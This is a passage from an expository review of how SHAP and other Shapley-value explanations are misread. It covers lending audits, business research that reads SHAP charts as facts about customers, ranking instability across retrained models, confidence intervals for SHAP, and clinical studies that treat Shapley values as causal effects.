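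Rudin and colleagues show that a rule based only on age can produce such a gap. They predicted a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. The false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, who were younger on average. Such a gap can still harm people whom a score wrongly labels as dangerous. Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime, so if the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can match the arrest data closely and still be unfair.

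A lender's auditor can't calculate all of these error rates, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The auditor can compare approval rates or denial rates, but the size of the disparity depends on which one is used. Under a common benchmark, the four-fifths rule, an approval rate below 80% of another group's is a concern. In the New York mortgage data, lenders approved 83.0% of Black applicants and 90.5% of white ones. The ratio is 92%, well above the threshold, but lenders denied Black applicants almost twice as often.

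Chance alone could also easily put the observed denial rate anywhere from 5% to 29% at a branch with 40 Black applicants and a true denial rate of 17%. Ferrara therefore recommends replacing fixed thresholds with statistical tests that account for each group's size, and reporting when a group is too small to support a conclusion.

Auditors can also test whether race still predicts the decision among applicants with the same legitimate qualifications. The New York regulator compared women and men this way for the Apple Card. Ferrara describes a version for secret ranking systems. It subtracts what the legitimate features predict from both the ranking and the protected characteristic, as double machine learning does, and measures the association that remains. The result depends on which features the auditor treats as legitimate. Counting the debt ratio as legitimate, for example, hides its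 part of the New York gap.

Whoever controls a model can manipulate its explanations to hide discrimination, so the auditor should work from the decisions themselves and, if possible, have access to the model. With that access, the auditor can also remove a suspect feature, retrain the model, and see how its accuracy and the gap between the groups change. SHAP values can help the auditor choose which features to test first. The results also matter under disparate impact law, which, as Rajamanickam describes it, lets a lender defend a feature that predicts repayment if no less discriminatory alternative is available. If removing the loan-to-value ratio narrowed the gap without reducing accuracy, the lender would have trouble justifying its use. If removing the debt ratio narrowed the gap but led the lender to approve many more people who then defaulted, a court or regulator would have to weigh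 the smaller gap against the additional defaults.

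## Business research that reads SHAP charts as findings about the world

Auditors of lenders and courts can compare an explanation with thousands of real decisions. Researchers in marketing, finance and management often train their own model, which nobody will use to make decisions. They want to learn about customers, products or firms, and a finding about the model alone is of little use to them, so it is tempting to write up the SHAP chart as if it described the customers.

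In its March 2026 revision, *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 77 of them (42.5%), the researchers drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. The rate in leading journals was 16.1%.

Suppose contract length has the largest SHAP values in a model that predicts which customers will cancel a subscription. The sentence "contract length is the key driver of cancellation" could then be a claim about the model, the data or causes. A count of papers that treat SHAP values as findings about the world therefore depends partly on how reviewers read ambiguous sentences. The count also measures how papers argue and not whether they are right, since a conclusion drawn from the wrong evidence can still be true.

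The 42.5% refers to claims about the data, which are weaker than claims about causes. A paper can be counted without giving advice, but some of the examples that Ragodos and colleagues name do give it. In *Extracting product design guidance from online reviews*, Park and Kim (2024) used reviews and product specifications to construct the sets of products that customers had chosen from. They trained a neural network on these choices, computed SHAP values, and used them to derive design guidance, including recommended ranges for a product's specifications.

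A recommended range is causal advice, because it assumes that more customers would choose the product if the manufacturer moved the specification into that range. The SHAP values show only that the network's prediction is higher there. If phones with large batteries mostly come from brands that people trust, and the network has no measure of trust, the SHAP value for a large battery will include some of the effect of that trust. Park and Kim validate their guidance by showing that it agrees with earlier market research. This gives some support, but it helps least with new features, which have been studied least.

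*Profit-Driven Weighted Classifier with Interpretable Ability for Customer Churn Prediction*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, is another example. A company can use a churn model to identify the customers most likely to leave without knowing why they leave, but it needs to know the causes when it decides what to offer them. In the renewal simulation, a chart made discounts look harmful although they slightly increased renewals.

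### Accurate models with wrong explanations

Ragodos and colleagues also tested whether such conclusions tend to be right. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each, so they knew the true effect of every feature on the outcome. They trained models on the data, explained them, and compared the explanations with the true effects in two ways. Direction alignment measures whether the explanation gives a feature's effect the right sign, and strength alignment measures whether features with larger true effects get more credit.

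High accuracy turned out to be necessary but not sufficient for SHAP values to reflect the patterns in the data. A model that predicts badly has not learned those patterns. But models that predict equally well can rely on different features, which is known as the Rashomon effect, so their SHAP values can conflict.

Suppose an online shop records how many sessions each customer has per month and how many minutes they spend on the site. The two features are near twins, with a correlation of 0.99. Measure both in standard deviations from the average, and let spending, also measured from its average, be

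$$Y = S + \text{noise}$$

where S is sessions and the noise has a variance of 1. Minutes, M, have no effect on spending. Here are four models the shop might end up with, and their marginal SHAP values for a customer who is two standard deviations above average on both features:

| Model's prediction | Variance explained | SHAP, sessions | SHAP, minutes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 50% | +2 | 0 | +2 |
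| M | 49% | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 0.5S + 0.5M | 49.8% | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 2S − M | 49% | +4 | −2 | +2 |

All four models make the same prediction for this customer, and their accuracy is almost the same. With 200 test customers, a gap of one percentage point is about as large as its sampling error. But in the model M, all the credit goes to a feature with no effect, and the model 2S − M makes it look as if customers who spend longer on the site buy less. A much larger test set would favour the true model here, but no amount of data would do so if the two columns were identical.

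The SHAP values are correct for each model. Model M is also right about the data in one sense, because minutes correlate with spending almost as strongly as sessions do (0.70 against 0.71). It fails because the test in the simulation is the effect of one feature with the others held fixed, as written into the formula. That test is stricter than correlation with the outcome and closer to what an adviser needs to know.

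Ragodos and colleagues propose a check that a researcher can run without knowing the truth. The researcher trains many models that predict about equally well, explains each of them, and sees whether the explanations agree. In the example, the four values for minutes are 0, +2, +1 and −2, so they do not support a conclusion about minutes.

Disagreement between models is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but agreement is only weak support for it. Any accurate model of the renewal data, for example, would probably raise its prediction for customers who report more bugs, so the models' explanations would all show an effect that doesn't exist. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that using these explanations to draw inferences about data is often inappropriate, even with precautions. They recommend using the explanations to suggest hypotheses that researchers then test in other ways.

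### Fifty features at the Bank of England

In June 2026 Cickovic and Serafino published an experiment in which mild correlations between features lowered the agreement between explanations and the truth to between 0.3 and 0.8. Each of their two datasets had 50,000 rows, and the outcome was a weighted sum of 50 features plus noise. They repeated the experiment 500 times and reported the agreement for the top ten features, which was negative in some runs. Features among the three with the largest true weights often fell far down the ranking or out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight took their places.

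The measure of agreement, Spearman's rho, is sensitive to single large errors when the list is short. For ten features it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{990}$$

where d is the distance between a feature's place in one ranking and its place in the other. If every feature swaps places with its neighbour, rho is 0.94. If one feature drops from first to last and the other nine each move up one place, rho is 0.45. A value between 0.3 and 0.8 could therefore mean that a ranking is mostly right but has one serious mistake.

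Cickovic and Serafino attribute the errors to the explanation methods, which treat features as independent. They write that correlation can hide the real drivers of a model's behaviour. But they checked the explanations against the formula that generated the data, so some of the errors may come from the fitted models.

The paper mentions conditional SHAP only as an alternative that is hard to scale, so its SHAP values were presumably marginal. If one applied marginal SHAP to the true formula, each value would be the feature's weight times its distance from the average, however strongly the features correlate. Features with equal spread would then be ranked in exactly the right order. For data of this kind, the definition of marginal SHAP therefore does not cause the errors.

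One of the four models was a linear regression, which should come close to this ideal. If the features and the noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and correlation increases the variance of each estimated weight tenfold, the standard error with 50,000 rows is only 0.014. Two features whose true weights differ by 0.1 would then almost never swap places. A large drop in agreement for this model would suggest another cause, such as features with different spreads or many nearly equal weights.

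The random forest, the boosted trees and the neural network, by contrast, can shift some of their reliance on a feature to features correlated with it and still predict almost as well, as the models of spending did. They can also make odd predictions for the unrealistic combinations of features that marginal SHAP gives them. The first problem comes from the fitted model, and the second from SHAP and the model together. Running SHAP on the true formula as well as on the fitted models would have shown how much each problem contributed.

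This matters mainly to an auditor, who wants to know about the model and would be wrong to dismiss a SHAP value because it disagrees with the data. For a researcher who wants to know about customers, the chart is unreliable either way. Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related features and varying a model's inputs to see how its output changes.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

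The two simulations compare explanations with a known truth. Real data have no such yardstick, but a researcher can still retrain a model and see whether the chart stays the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that for correlated features no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that if one feature has more importance in a model than another, the ranking puts it higher.
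- It is stable, meaning that the ranking is the same for every model that training might have produced.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which requires the credits to add up.)

The theorem assumes that two features in a correlated group can come out in either order, depending on the model. For example, one model of spending might rely more on sessions and another more on minutes. A ranking that is both complete and stable must put the same feature first for both models. If that feature is sessions, the ranking is not faithful to the second model.

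Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. The result is less dramatic than the paper's title suggests, because no single description can be true of two models that differ, and nothing in the argument is specific to SHAP. It helps show what different readers have to give up. An auditor of one lender's model can do without stability, meaning an explanation that stays the same across the possible models, because only that model made the decisions. A researcher writing about customers needs stability, because chance determined which of those models the computer produced.

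The size of the problem depends on the type of model. Boosted trees are built one after another, and each corrects the errors of those before it. If an early tree splits on sessions, it removes most of what minutes could have explained, so later trees have less use for minutes. Random choices during training, such as which rows each tree sees, can determine which feature goes first. For two features with correlation ρ, Caraker and colleagues derive that the favoured one gets

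$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as much importance as the other. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3. In their tests with XGBoost, the favoured feature got only 1.3 to 2.5 times as many splits, depending on the depth of the trees, so the formula greatly overstates the imbalance.

The lasso, a linear model with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. A random forest, which trains its trees separately, spreads the credit almost evenly across the group. A researcher who switches from one to the other can therefore get a very different SHAP chart without learning anything new about the customers.

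### How often it happens

Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a standard breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of tumour cells. Two of the measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98. Their order in the SHAP ranking had a flip rate of 48%, where 50% would mean the order was random. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 had a flip rate of 2%, because one measurement was clearly more important than the other. Rankings become unstable when features are both strongly correlated and similarly important.

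Varying the test data between models exaggerated the effect. In the main experiment, each model had its own split of the data into training and test sets, and 162 of the 435 feature pairs had a flip rate above 10%. When all 50 models used the same split, 102 did.

Caraker and colleagues separated the model's contribution to instability from the explainer's, which the Bank staff's design could not do. When they trained 20 neural networks on the same dataset and explained them with Kernel SHAP, 87% of the pairs were unstable. When they explained a single network 20 times, using a different random sample of 50 reference cases each time, only 11% were unstable, and 4% were with samples of 200. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks. The experiment tested whether explanations agree with one another, which is easier to achieve than agreement with the truth.

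Other methods are no more stable. Permutation importance, which scrambles one feature at a time and measures the drop in accuracy, gave unstable rankings for 91% of the pairs in the breast cancer data, compared with 41% for TreeSHAP.

A researcher can easily miss the problem because a chart may be reproducible. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models without randomly sampling rows or columns, and all 50 were identical whatever the random seed. When they kept the seed fixed and trained each model on a different 80% of the rows, 45 pairs became unstable. Sharing the code and the seed lets other people reproduce the chart, but doesn't show whether a slightly different sample of customers would produce the same one.

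They trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets and found unstable rankings in 68% of the datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in its less common order in at least three of the 20 models. A dataset with many features can easily meet this criterion. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. The unstable pair could also be near the bottom of the ranking, where readers are unlikely to look.

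In their own case study of German credit data, for example, the two features that swapped places in 40% of the models were the applicant's type of job and whether the applicant owned a telephone. Neither is among the top four features in the combined ranking, which are checking account status, loan duration, loan amount and loan purpose. The swap would not have affected an article about the main predictors of default.

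LendingClub's data on 32,581 loans gave the opposite result. A borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their importance ranking stayed stable because age was about three times as important. So a researcher can't assume that a ranking is unstable just because features correlate, and has to retrain the model to find out. According to Caraker and colleagues, five models are enough for a first check, which compares the average gap between two features' importance with how much that gap varies from model to model.

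### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging each feature's mean absolute SHAP value across them. In simulated data, this brought the flip rate within correlated groups below 1%. The resulting ranking is incomplete because truly interchangeable features end up tied.

Averaging worked less well on the breast cancer data, where the flip rate of the perimeter and area measurements was still 45% with averages of 10 models and 30% with averages of 25. The reported rate of zero for averages of 50 is weak evidence because only 50 models were trained, apparently enough for just one such average. In general, the number of models needed grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the gap in importance between two features, so features that differ very little may need hundreds.

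Averaging also can't show which of two closely correlated features matters. If the shop averaged models S and M, sessions and minutes would get equal importance. This result would be the same every time, but it would still be wrong about minutes, which have no effect. The average fairly represents what this type of model learns from the data, and it keeps a researcher from reporting an accident of training as a discovery.

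Adding the SHAP values of related features is often more informative than reading each one separately. In the table of spending models, the values for sessions and minutes sum to +2 in every row, even in the model that gives minutes a negative value. The signed values have to be added before taking the absolute value, because adding absolute values would give 2 for three of the models and 6 for the fourth. The shop could report that activity on the site predicts spending, which is true and stable across the models, but it would have to run an experiment to find out whether encouraging more sessions or longer ones would raise sales.

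Averaging would be a mistake for refusal letters. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary, bonus and overtime, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 models. For 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the top reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used. The most common swap was between salary and bonus.

The paper presents the average over the 25 models as a defensible explanation for regulators. But only one model refused the applicant, and US law requires the lender to give the actual reasons. If that model relied on the bonus, a letter that cites salary because the other 24 models relied on it would be false. The 43.2% is a good reason for a lender to worry about how arbitrary its choice of model was. The lender might respond by making decisions with a combination of the models, but the explanation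 should still describe whatever made the decision.

### Confidence intervals for SHAP

Retraining shows how much a chart varies, but researchers making claims about the data usually also report the uncertainty of their estimates. Bar charts of mean absolute SHAP values normally have no error bars. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) derive confidence intervals for these values in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*.

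Their first step is to change what the SHAP values explain. In place of a fitted model they use the true average outcome for people with given features:

$$\mu_0(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$$

The quantity to estimate is the mean absolute SHAP value of this unknown function. This value is a property of the population, so the Rashomon effect doesn't apply to it. In the shop's data the true function is S, so the importance of minutes is zero, whichever model the shop trained.

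The obvious estimate is to train a model, compute its SHAP values and average their sizes. This doesn't give valid intervals, because errors in the model pass straight into the result, and they would have to shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size, which is generally impossible. Whitehouse and colleagues add correction terms, as double machine learning does. The formula is simplest for the mean squared SHAP value. For two randomly drawn people, with features X and X′, they average

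$$\phi(X)^2 + 2\phi(X)\bigl[\psi(X, X') - \phi(X)\bigr] + \alpha(X')\bigl[Y' - \mu(X')\bigr]$$

Here φ(X) is the estimated SHAP value for the first person, and ψ is the value when the second person is the only reference. The middle term corrects errors in φ. The last term subtracts the model's prediction μ from the second person's real outcome Y′ and multiplies the difference by a weight α that depends on how often combinations of features occur. Unlike ordinary SHAP values, these estimates depend on the real outcome.

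The absolute value needs an extra step because its graph has a corner at zero, and many people may have a SHAP value of exactly zero. The method replaces |φ| with a smooth curve,

$$|\phi|\,\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

and makes β larger as the sample grows, so that the curve approaches the absolute value at the right speed. The corrected estimate then has the usual bell-shaped sampling error, and a 95% interval follows from its standard error.

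These intervals answer a business researcher's question better than a bar chart does, but the proof requires that the feature combinations marginal SHAP creates not be too rare in the real data. This condition is demanding, though Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild. For two features that follow bell curves, the correlation must be below 0.5. Many mildly correlated features can also break the condition. If 50 such features all have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the total of any 25 has a correlation of 0.86 with the total of the rest. The intervals may still work reasonably well when the condition fails, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and rankings are most likely to be unstable in these cases.

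The renewal simulation shows the limits of the intervals. The true importance of ad spend is zero, but ad spend follows so closely from usage and the last upgrade that most combinations of the three are impossible, which violates the condition. Discounts are a different problem because the company's records leave out product need. With enough customers, the company could estimate the importance of discounts very precisely, but most of that importance would still come from product need.

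## Medical studies that treat Shapley values as causal effects

Some medical researchers openly treat Shapley values as causal effects, while business researchers often draw causal conclusions about customers from a model without saying that the conclusions are causal. *A model for understanding the causes and consequences of walking impairments* (Schwartz, Steele and colleagues, 2022) presents Shapley values as the sizes of causal effects on how people walk. Its data come from 9,504 patients of a gait clinic in Minnesota. Most were children, and 70% had cerebral palsy.

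The researchers first drew a causal diagram from medical knowledge. It has 10 nodes, including age, diagnosis, bodily impairments, gait, energy use and mobility, and 23 arrows. For each question, they used software to work out from the diagram which other variables the model had to include. They then fitted a flexible model that adds up many small decision trees and computed Shapley values for the features they were asking about.

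### What the diagram contributes

Let A be an impairment, Y an outcome, and C the other variables in the model. The marginal payoff for A alone is

$$v(\{A\}) = \mathbb{E}_C\bigl[f(a, C)\bigr] \approx \mathbb{E}_C\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A=a, C]\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(A=a)]$$

The approximation holds if the model predicts well. The last equality holds only if C contains, roughly, all the confounders and nothing that A affects. SHAP computes the first expression whatever C contains, and only the diagram justifies the last equality.

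Suppose one standard deviation more strength raises a mobility score by 6 points directly and by 4 more through a better gait. For a patient one standard deviation stronger than average, a model without gait gives strength a SHAP value of +10, and a model with gait gives +6. Both values are correct for their models, but a physiotherapist who wants to know the benefit of strengthening needs the total effect, +10. Schwartz and colleagues therefore left gait out when they studied how impairments affect mobility. To estimate the direct effect of age on the energy used in walking, they included gait and impairments to remove the indirect effects.

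One model therefore can't answer every causal question about its features. In the mobility model, the Shapley value for age would leave out any effect age has through strength. Epidemiologists use the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading every coefficient in a regression table as the same kind of effect. A SHAP chart that ranks all of a model's features can lead readers to make the same mistake.

Energy use fell by about 0.9 standard deviations as children grew up, mostly between the ages of 5 and 12. The clinic's patients who had selective dorsal rhizotomy, an operation that cuts some nerve roots to reduce spasticity, were on average 6.3 years old before it and 7.8 at follow-up. Schwartz and colleagues argue that doctors probably credited the operation with some of the improvement that came from growing up.

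### How far to trust the gait diagram

The best support for the study comes from actual interventions. The model estimated that each degree of twist in the shin bone turns the foot by about 0.6 degrees, and each degree of twist in the thigh bone by about 0.3. Among patients whose surgeons had corrected only one of these bones, the foot turned by about 0.7 degrees for each degree of correction to the shin and 0.3 for each degree of correction to the thigh. The match is good, but this effect was the least in doubt, since a rotated shin carries the foot with it. Nobody checked the results for energy use or self-esteem in a similar way.

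A diagram also implies that certain variables should be unrelated once others are held fixed, which researchers can test. The gait diagram implies 496 such conditions. Schwartz and colleagues tested only 50, because they judged most of the tests unreliable for involving 15 or more variables. Many of the 50 only confirmed that walking speed is step length times step rate. All the partial correlations were below 0.20, but that is a loose standard. With this many patients, chance would rarely produce a partial correlation above 0.03 for most of the variables.

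Severity is the most worrying omission. Severe cerebral palsy may make a child weaker and also limit mobility in ways unrelated to strength, and the broad diagnosis categories don't capture this. Clinicians rate severity on a standard scale, but they do so partly by watching skills such as climbing stairs, which strength affects. Including the scale would have risked controlling for a consequence of strength, but the researchers risked missing a confounder by leaving it out. They did not calculate how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change their results.

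The paper's wording is also inconsistent. It describes Shapley values as an "easily interpreted method for quantifying causal effects", which is false of Shapley values in general and defensible here only because of the diagram and the adjustment. A paragraph later, it warns that the values don't necessarily predict the effect of treatment. For example, a surgeon might fully correct a twisted thigh bone that makes a patient's feet turn in. If the patient then compensates by rotating the pelvis half as far as the correction, the operation achieves only half of the estimated effect.

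### Hidden sources and lung nodules

Hospital records can contain thousands of variables, far too many for a hand-drawn diagram. Lasko, Stead and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised discovery of clinical disease signatures using probabilistic independence*, replaced the diagram with an assumption about hidden causes. They supposed that each disease process has its own source, that the sources are statistically independent, and that each leaves a pattern, or signature, on the record. From 269,099 patients they took 630,000 snapshots of 9,195 variables, and they used a technique called independent component analysis to split the data matrix X into

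$$X = A\,S$$

Each of the 2,000 columns of A is a signature, and S records how strongly each snapshot shows each source.

In the renewal simulation, the economy's SHAP values matched its causal effect because two conditions held. The first was that the economy was independent of the other features, and the technique makes the sources nearly independent of one another by construction. The second, that no hidden variable affects both a source and the outcome, remains an assumption. Lasko and colleagues also assume that the variables affect one another linearly, that the causal diagram has no loops, and that the sources aren't normally distributed.

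To test the method, the researchers took 13,252 patients who had a lung nodule (a small spot on the lung) and no history of cancer. They trained models to predict from the sources whether each patient would be diagnosed with lung cancer within three years. They then ranked the sources by SHAP value as causes of malignant or benign nodules and compared them with a published list of causes.

| Check | Malignant | Benign |
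|---|---|---|
| Listed causes that match at least one of the 2,000 signatures | 12 of 13 | 7 of 23 |
| Top 20 sources that are on the list | 6 | 6 |
| Others with at least moderate support in the literature | 7 | 7 |
| Others with weak or mixed support | 3 | 4 |
| Others with no support | 4 | 3 |

The first row, which supplies the headline figure of 92%, shows that the signatures cover most of the listed diseases. It does not test SHAP, and the researchers learned the signatures without using the nodule outcome. The support for the causal ranking depends on the other rows, where 6 of the top 20 in each column are on the list. According to the abstract, the remaining 14 sources of malignancy all had support in the literature, but the researchers report in the results section that they found none for four of them.

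The standard for support was also generous. A signature of treated angina counted as a moderately supported cause of benign nodules, partly because it included aspirin and simvastatin, which have known anti-inflammatory and anticancer properties. With 2,000 sources and a literature this large, a search for indirect links will often find some.

One of the top "causes" of malignancy that Lasko and colleagues identified was a proxy for the length of the patient's record. Another was a signature of an uncomplicated recent pregnancy, for which they found no evidence. A longer record can't cause cancer, so at least one of the assumptions must have failed for that source. The three types of model they trained also gave different effects for the same sources. They thought the random forest's list made the most clinical sense. If that judgment influenced which list they compared with the literature,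 the comparison makes the method look better than it is.

Perhaps the most useful finding doesn't depend on a causal interpretation. Some patients' records resembled a lung cancer signature in everything except the cancer codes, and the model rated their nodules as more likely to be malignant. Most patients who were later diagnosed with that cancer were in this group. A hospital could use such a signal to choose whom to examine first. Lasko and colleagues go further in their introduction, suggesting that treatments for the inferred causes would be the "optimal and precise treatments for the patient". In their discussion, they acknowledge that they haven't established the sources as definitive, and no single source raised the probability of cancer by as much as three percentage points on average.

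### Papers that print a disclaimer

Many other clinical papers warn readers not to infer causes from their SHAP charts. Grout and colleagues did so in the study that found blood pressure drugs in a hypertension model. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) devote a subsection of *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* to the warning. Their model predicts whether a cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) will lead to a live birth, and the woman's age and embryo quality have the largest SHAP values. They write that these values are not evidence that changing either feature would change the chance of a birth.

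The warning is necessary because of how Fu and colleagues measured embryo quality. Their five-level scale combines the quality of the embryos with the number transferred, so moving from level 1 to level 2 means transferring two poor embryos instead of one. A clinician who read the chart as causal might attribute the effect of an extra embryo to better embryo quality. The uses that Fu and colleagues propose, counselling patients and deciding which data to collect, are consistent with the warning because they require only good predictions.

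Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, predict calcium deposits in the coronary arteries of people aged 35 to 45. They repeat the disclaimer several times but suggest a biological mechanism for nearly every feature in the model. They label these mechanisms as hypotheses, but such explanations are easy to come up with, even for a feature that shows little association with the outcome on its own. Pulse has the fourth-largest SHAP value, and the paper suggests that it may reflect the tone of the nervous system, stiff arteries or fitness. Yet in the training data, the median pulse was 79 in people with deposits and 80 in people without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Another feature may be masking a real association. For example, men had far more deposits, and if they also tend to have slower pulses,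 this could hide an association between a faster pulse and deposits. Pulse may instead be a suppressor, a feature that improves predictions by correcting for irrelevant variation in another feature. The SHAP value doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

Li and colleagues suggest lifestyle counselling for people with high scores. This is consistent with their disclaimer, because it uses the score to choose whom to counsel without assuming that the top features are the ones to change. Only about one in ten of the people the model flagged had deposits, so the follow-up has to be cheap and harmless.

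*Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, published in July 2026, separates prediction from causation less clearly. It predicts how patients respond to GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and weight loss. It disclaims any causal reading and notes that top features may only mark severe disease or complex treatment. A few sentences later, it suggests that the results may help to guide earlier monitoring or "therapeutic optimization", though it calls these uses exploratory. Monitoring needs only a prediction, but optimising a treatment means changing it to get a better result. If patients who take many diabetes drugs respond poorly because their disease is severe, stopping one of the drugs wouldn't improve their response.

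Causal language can also enter when one paper cites another. The June 2026 paper *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* says an earlier SHAP analysis revealed a "dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and heart disease. In toxicology, that phrase means that more of the substance does more harm, which a SHAP curve can't establish.

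No review seems to have counted how often clinical papers treat SHAP values as causal effects. The review by Ragodos and colleagues covers business research. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI for kidney disease published in October 2026, found that only 16 of 169 studies reported any explanation method, and seven of those used SHAP. It didn't record what the researchers inferred from the explanations.

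*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026), a guide for clinical modellers, states that SHAP values are not evidence of causal effects and that identifying causes requires separate methods. It also proposes that a model should fail review if its main features lack a plausible mechanism. This rule can confuse prediction with causation. It could reject a sound predictor, such as the fall-risk assessment in the heart attack model, and accept a faulty one, such as the blood pressure drugs in the hypertension model.

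### Building causal assumptions into SHAP

Several variants of SHAP take a causal diagram as an input. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, change the value function so that the known features are set in the world and not merely observed:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Unlike the marginal version, this version lets a change in one feature carry over to the features it affects. If obesity causes sleep apnoea, setting a patient's value for obesity also changes the expected value for apnoea.

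Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but add features only in orders where known causes come before their effects. This gives up Shapley's condition that interchangeable players get equal amounts. It also lets an analyst who knows only that age comes before education use that fact without specifying the rest of the causal order.

Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on four diagrams that fit the same data. Suppose a model predicts how many hours of sleep a patient loses from the severity of sleep apnoea alone, at one hour per standard deviation, and ignores obesity. The correlation between the two is 0.6, and the patient is two standard deviations above average on both, so the prediction is two hours above average. These are the hours credited to each feature:

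| What the diagram assumes | Causal: obesity | Causal: apnoea | Asymmetric: obesity | Asymmetric: apnoea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity causes apnoea | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Apnoea causes obesity | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A genetic trait causes both | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Each causes the other | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

In the first row, setting obesity alone raises the expected apnoea by 0.6 × 2, or 1.2. The causal version averages this 1.2 with the zero that obesity adds when apnoea comes first. The asymmetric version allows only the order that starts with obesity, so obesity gets all 1.2. The third row shows a weakness of the asymmetric version, which gives obesity credit for an association that comes from a shared genetic cause, because it conditions on observed feature values instead of setting them.

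Ordinary SHAP gives the same values in all four rows, 0 and 2 in the marginal version and 0.6 and 1.4 in the conditional version. All four diagrams predict the same data on these two features, so adding more patients could not show which row is right. An analyst who picks the wrong diagram gets the answer from another row and cannot detect the mistake from the output.

Even with a correct causal diagram, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues explain the model's prediction rather than the real outcome. In the lighter example, giving somebody a lighter raises the model's score, so the lighter gets a large causal Shapley value. The do-SHAP variant avoids this by replacing the prediction in the formula with the real outcome, but it then no longer describes the model.

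Frye and colleagues applied their version of Shapley values to American census data, with a neural network that predicts who earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They required age, sex, race and native country to be added before the other eight features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small value in the ordinary analysis and the largest in the new one, which also credits it for what it reveals about occupation, marital status and hours worked. The causal reading is fairly safe for sex, since little else in a person's life affects it. It is riskier for native country, which can be correlated with parents' wealth and schooling.

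### When the diagram is wrong

Both methods need knowledge from outside the data. Jullum and colleagues' software includes both, and the user must supply the causal ordering. For the causal version, the user must also state which groups of features have hidden common causes.

Asymmetric Shapley values can change a lot when the analyst adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. For a case with output 1, each feature gets 1/4. If the analyst adds an arrow of strength zero from the first feature to the second, the data don't change, but the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2. The causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

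Tests on other methods that use causal diagrams suggest that missing and reversed arrows do more harm than extra ones. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes a method that passes credit along a causal diagram but is not based on Shapley values. The researchers removed, added or reversed 25%, 50% or 75% of the arrows. The attributions got worse after removals and reversals but held up well after additions, probably because the method relearned the relationships each time and could assign almost no effect to a false arrow.

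An attribution method should respond when a change to the diagram alters which features can come first, as *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which tests a related method on the same census data, points out. Reporting results under several diagrams is sensible. Bucur's *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values* mentions a study of social conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in the United States that used three plausible diagrams. If a feature's value is large under all three, the conclusion depends less on any one of them, though all three could still share an error.

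Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, propose a method that requires much less than a causal diagram. They change one input of a model, keep the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over many people. They prove that this average is nonzero for the direct causes of the outcome, and only for them, if the model has learned the data's probabilities perfectly, no variable is missing, no feature is a consequence of the outcome, and the data contain no accidental cancellations. The condition about consequences is realistic because a doctor can usually tell which measurements come after a disease.

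The assumption that no variable is missing is much less plausible. When a direct cause is unrecorded, Cheng and colleagues accept its proxies as substitutes, so carrying a lighter would count as a correct finding if a questionnaire left out smoking. This may be good enough for an expert judging whether a model relies on sensible variables, but it doesn't help a doctor decide what to change. The method also finds only direct causes, so it would miss smoking if the model included a perfect measurement of the cell damage smoking causes.

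### Inferring the diagram from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to get the diagram from the data itself. They use the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link when the two are independent once certain others are held fixed. It then works out the direction of some of the remaining arrows. A second algorithm estimates each feature's total effect on the outcome, Wᵢ. The method computes Shapley values φᵢ that respect the diagram, multiplies each by a weight γᵢ, and rescales the results so that they add up to the prediction minus the base value:

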